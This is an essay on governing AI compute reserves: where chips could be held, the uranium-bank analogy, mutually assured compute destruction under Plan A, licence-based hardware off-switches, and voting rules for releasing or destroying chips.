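Each state could keep its share at home under foreign inspection, which is close to what Scher and colleagues propose for all large clusters. Under their treaty, each country would have to update its register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips, and the treaty's technical body would have to approve each move. *Article VII* of an earlier version of the treaty requires owners to power off any chips whose use inspectors can't verify, and requires inspectors to keep checking that the chips stay off.

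Home custody needs no new institution, and the state can reach its chips quickly in an emergency. However, the state can also expel the inspectors and start training the same day. The parties could delay training somewhat by removing the fast network cables and storing them abroad.

If the chips were in a third country, their owner could seize them only by invading the host or winning its cooperation. But the host would gain power over both rivals, and either might bribe or threaten it. An international body could own the chips instead and employ guards and technicians from several countries. It would still need a host country, but no single state would have a legal claim to the chips.

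### The uranium bank

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already owns a shared reserve of a dangerous material, low-enriched uranium. Since 2019 its bank in Kazakhstan has held about 90 tonnes, roughly enough to fill one large reactor. The United States, the European Union and other donors gave $150 million to create the bank, including $50 million from a charity backed by Warren Buffett.

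A member state can buy from the bank if an exceptional disruption cuts off its supply and it can't get uranium on the market or from another government. The state must also have a full inspection agreement with the IAEA and no unresolved questions about its compliance. The agency's Director General decides whether a request meets these criteria, which the governing board approved in advance. The buyer pays before delivery, so the IAEA can replace what it sells. The agency also signed transit agreements with Russia and China, because Kazakhstan is landlocked.

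A compute reserve would need similar arrangements in place before an emergency. The host would have to promise not to seize the chips or cut off their power and network connections. The parties would also have to agree on who could apply and for what purposes, and on who would pay for replacements.

The comparison with the uranium bank fails when it comes to theft. A state that stole low-enriched uranium would need many centrifuges to enrich it further before using it in a bomb, whereas a state that captured a working data center could start training at once. The bank is also small, and its uranium doesn't become obsolete as chips do.

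Chips have one advantage over uranium, though, because applicants can use them remotely. The IAEA has to ship uranium to the buyer and then rely on inspections to make sure nobody misuses it. The operator of a compute reserve could keep the chips and end an applicant's session if the applicant broke the rules.

### Plan A and mutually assured compute destruction

Plan A, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026 as *AI 2040*, would delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In the project's scenario, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029. *Introducing Plan A* says they would take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace almost all existing ones, and move them to licensed data centers that each side could audit. Developers would publish their frontier research. AI would keep improving until the mid-2030s, then pause at about the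 level of top human experts while those systems worked on making more powerful AI safe.

The project would have the world keep adding chips because it thinks safer AI designs may need much more compute. It also thinks governments can keep chips away from secret projects more easily than they can keep algorithms away from them.

Those chips would make a collapse dangerous, and a collapse is quite likely. *five counterintuitive insights from plan a*, a post by one of the plan's co-authors, reports an estimate that there is about a 50% chance an international slowdown would break down or seriously deteriorate within ten years. *Introducing Plan A* points out that the Iran nuclear deal barely lasted two years.

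The project proposes mutually assured compute destruction (MACD), in which each side could destroy the data centers the other had built since the deal. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, describes two ways to do this in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. New American chips could stop working unless they kept receiving codes from China, and new Chinese chips would need codes from the United States. The United States could also build its new data centers in Mongolia, next to China, while China built its own in Canada.

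Placing the data centers abroad should make destroying the chips less likely to start a war. If the deal collapsed, the United States could not defend data centers in Mongolia, so its staff would destroy the chips before Chinese troops arrived. If the chips were in Virginia, China would have to fire missiles at the data centers, and a wider war would be much more likely. Kokotajlo is open to hosts other than these two, which might accept the data centers in return for money, part ownership or influence over AI.

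Under Plan A, each side would also have an agreed stock of chips in "cold storage" to fall back on if the deal collapsed. This is the plan's closest equivalent to a compute reserve. The stocks would be small enough to be less dangerous, and their sizes would roughly match the balance of power before the deal. According to Forethought, the United States would hold 80% of the stored compute, China 8% and the rest of the world 12%.

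### How an off-switch would work

A state that seized a data center could disconnect it from the internet and shield it from radio signals to block any command to switch off. Designers therefore want chips that stop unless they keep receiving permission to run. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a 2024 proposal by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, for chips that can't run without an operating licence.

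In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) proposes putting thousands of small circuits called security blocks in each chip.

1. The block generates a random number, which the chip's owner passes to whoever controls the licences.
2. The licensor signs the number with a secret key and returns it.
3. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its wiring. If the signature is valid, the block adds a set amount to its usage allowance.
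4. Each operation uses up some of the allowance. When none is left, the block stops doing its part of the chip's work, such as routing data.

The owner can't reuse an old licence, because each licence matches only one random number. The allowance starts at zero whenever the chip powers on, so a switched-off reserve could not start without new licences.

A thief would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the chip. Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would take up about 0.5% of an H100. Petrie designed the system mainly against a secret private project with a budget of about $1 billion. A state would be harder to stop, since it might help design or manufacture the chips, or know of a secret flaw in the cryptography. Petrie suggests using several kinds of block in each chip and taking apart a random sample of finished chips to look for sabotage.

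The secret keys need protection too. Anyone who stole them could issue unlimited licences, and if someone destroyed every copy, the chips would never run again. Petrie recommends keeping backups in several places, using different keys for different batches of chips, and requiring several parties to sign each licence. With joint signatures, the parties could build a reserve's release rule into its chips. For example, if each licence needed both an American and a Chinese signature, neither country could start the chips alone.

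A network failure could shut down chips by accident, so Petrie suggests licences that last for days. But longer licences give a cheater more time. In three days, a million H100s at 40% of their 16-bit speed could complete about a fifth of a 2025-sized frontier run, and ten million could complete two. Licences for a large fleet would therefore have to be short, which makes accidental shutdowns more likely.

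None of this would help with existing chips, so an early reserve would have to rely on guards and disconnected power.

### Whether anyone would use it

A government might use an off-switch to bully its rival. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that China could gain by destroying both countries' compute if the American economy depended on compute more than China's did. An unstable leader might also use the switch for no good reason. Kokotajlo wants destruction to be so damaging to both sides that neither would threaten it over a tariff. That protection is weakest when one side has much less to lose than the other.

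Forethought worries more that nobody would use the switch. Fear of retaliation keeps the peace under nuclear deterrence by stopping each side from attacking, but under MACD it would stop a state from punishing a rival that had broken the deal.

Suppose a state would lose $D$ by destroying its rival's compute and having its own destroyed in return. If it does nothing, there is a probability $q$ that it suffers a much larger loss $L$, such as conquest or extinction. It should act only if $qL > D$. If $L$ is ten times $D$, a rival can pursue any project that seems less than 10% likely to cause the disaster without provoking an attack. $D$ would also grow as the economy came to depend on AI. Forethought adds that the destruction would have to include chip factories and robot-run industry, or the cheat could quickly rebuild.

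China would have a further reason to hesitate. By 2040 in Plan A, it has more than half as much compute as the United States, but it would have a tenth as much if only the cold storage survived.

Kokotajlo concedes that a state might call its rivals' bluff. He replies that the rivals would hold back only if they thought the project was probably safe, and that the world would at least have had several years to prepare. However, this reply is weakest if regulators approve something dangerous, which he says is his main concern.

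States would also have less warning than under nuclear deterrence. Radar can detect a missile launch, but experts might disagree about whether an AI project was dangerous. Plan A would reduce this problem by publishing research activity as it happened, and a sudden gap in the records would also be a warning. Forethought still fears that a delay of a few days could be too long. It suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb data centers without human approval if they detect a violation. But if such a system had a 1% chance of a false alarm each year, there would be almost a 10% chance of at least one false alarm in a decade.

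Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a related idea that does not depend on an agreement, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which rivals sabotage any state's aggressive bid to dominate through AI. MACD would make that sabotage easier and less bloody, because both sides would accept in advance that their new data centers were vulnerable. States that never agreed to MACD could still attack each other's data centers, but with a greater risk of escalation.

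### Who could release the chips

MIRI's draft treaty offers one model for governing a reserve. It creates an Executive Council, whose only initial members are the United States and China, and a technical body that runs inspections and proposes rule changes. The council acts by consensus, and either member can veto the technical body's decisions. The council appoints the body's Director-General for four years, renewable once, and can dismiss them at any time. Other countries can join the council's discussions by invitation.

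The council could approve large releases from the reserve and let the Director-General approve small ones for up to 30 days. The draft allows the same period for urgent rule changes. A fixed cap on the size of these small releases would limit the damage from a bad decision. For example, 48,000 H100s running at 40% of their 16-bit speed for 30 days could complete only a tenth of a 2025-sized frontier training run.

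The voting rule affects how likely both deadlock and abuse are. The table assumes that each member independently has a 90% chance of supporting a justified release and a 20% chance of supporting an unjustified one.

| Rule | Justified releases approved | Unjustified releases approved |
|---|---|---|
| Both of two members | 81% | 4% |
| All five members | 59% | 0.03% |
| Three of five members | 99% | 6% |

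Real governments would not vote independently, because allies would vote together and a member might block help with an epidemic to win a concession on trade. Under MIRI's draft, even an inspection of a suspected site needs the council's consensus, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own territory.

Majority voting prevents one state from blocking a release, but could let a group of allies unlock the chips over a rival's objection. The United States and China would probably refuse to join if other countries could outvote them.

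An automatic rule could release chips whenever a specified event occurred, such as the World Health Organization declaring a global health emergency. Nobody could delay the release, but whoever controlled the declaration would decide when the chips were released. A cyberattack would make a poor trigger, because a state could stage one.

Automatic rules seem better suited to locking the chips again. Under the Iran nuclear deal, if one participant reported a serious breach, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended, and any permanent member could veto that vote. Britain, France and Germany used this mechanism in 2025, but Russia and China rejected the result, so even an automatic rule depends on states to carry it out. Chips in a compute reserve could enforce the rule themselves by stopping when their licences ran out.

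A reasonable compromise would be to require both the United States and China to approve large releases, and to end every release automatically unless both renewed it. The two countries would sometimes deadlock, and a delay during an epidemic could lead to deaths. But governments could use other chips in the meantime, whereas a wrongful release of a large reserve might be impossible to reverse.

### Destroying the chips instead

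Destroying the reserve would prevent anyone from seizing it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that keeping chips may make breakout time too short. If governments dismantled the chips and the industry that makes them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. Their treaty keeps the chips anyway, so that people can go on using existing AI and governments are more likely to sign. Inspectors would supervise and certify the destruction of any chips that owners scrap, and would count a broken chip as working until then.

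Destroying chips while the factories keep running would achieve little. A state that destroyed 900,000 of its 1 million H100-equivalents would raise its breakout time for a 2025-sized run from 14 days to 145. But the world added about 13 million H100-equivalents in 2025, a rate that would replace the destroyed chips in less than a month. Governments would therefore have to close the supply chain too. That is feasible because so few companies make the key equipment, but the most advanced factories also make processors for phones and ordinary computers.

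Forethought leans towards a milder alternative, which would ban new AI chips and factories while letting software improve slowly. If this went badly, governments could build more chips later, but persuading them to destroy valuable existing data centers would be much harder. The main drawback is that making AI more capable through better software is probably riskier than through more compute. Better software could also leak to hidden projects.

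Kokotajlo calls this alternative reasonable and says he would be very happy with it. He prefers Plan A's approach because governments can destroy chips, but nobody can uninvent an algorithm. He also expects new kinds of AI to be riskier than larger versions of familiar ones. If a safe design needed ten times as much compute, a world with plenty of chips could still run it.

He objects to a complete shutdown of AI development because it would probably break down eventually, and progress would then resume at full speed. This objection is weaker if governments have also dismantled the factories, since anyone who wanted to race would have to rebuild them first. But hidden chips would then matter more, because a secret cluster of 100,000, which would be tiny beside the declared data centers in Plan A, might be the largest in the world if all the others had been destroyed.

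A reserve could avoid some of this danger by using chips that can't train new models. The Plan A co-author suggests that cold storage could include specialised chips with a safe model's weights built into the hardware, so they could run only that model. Hospitals and cyber defenders could use them in an emergency. A state that seized them could still use the model for research, but it would need other chips to train a successor.
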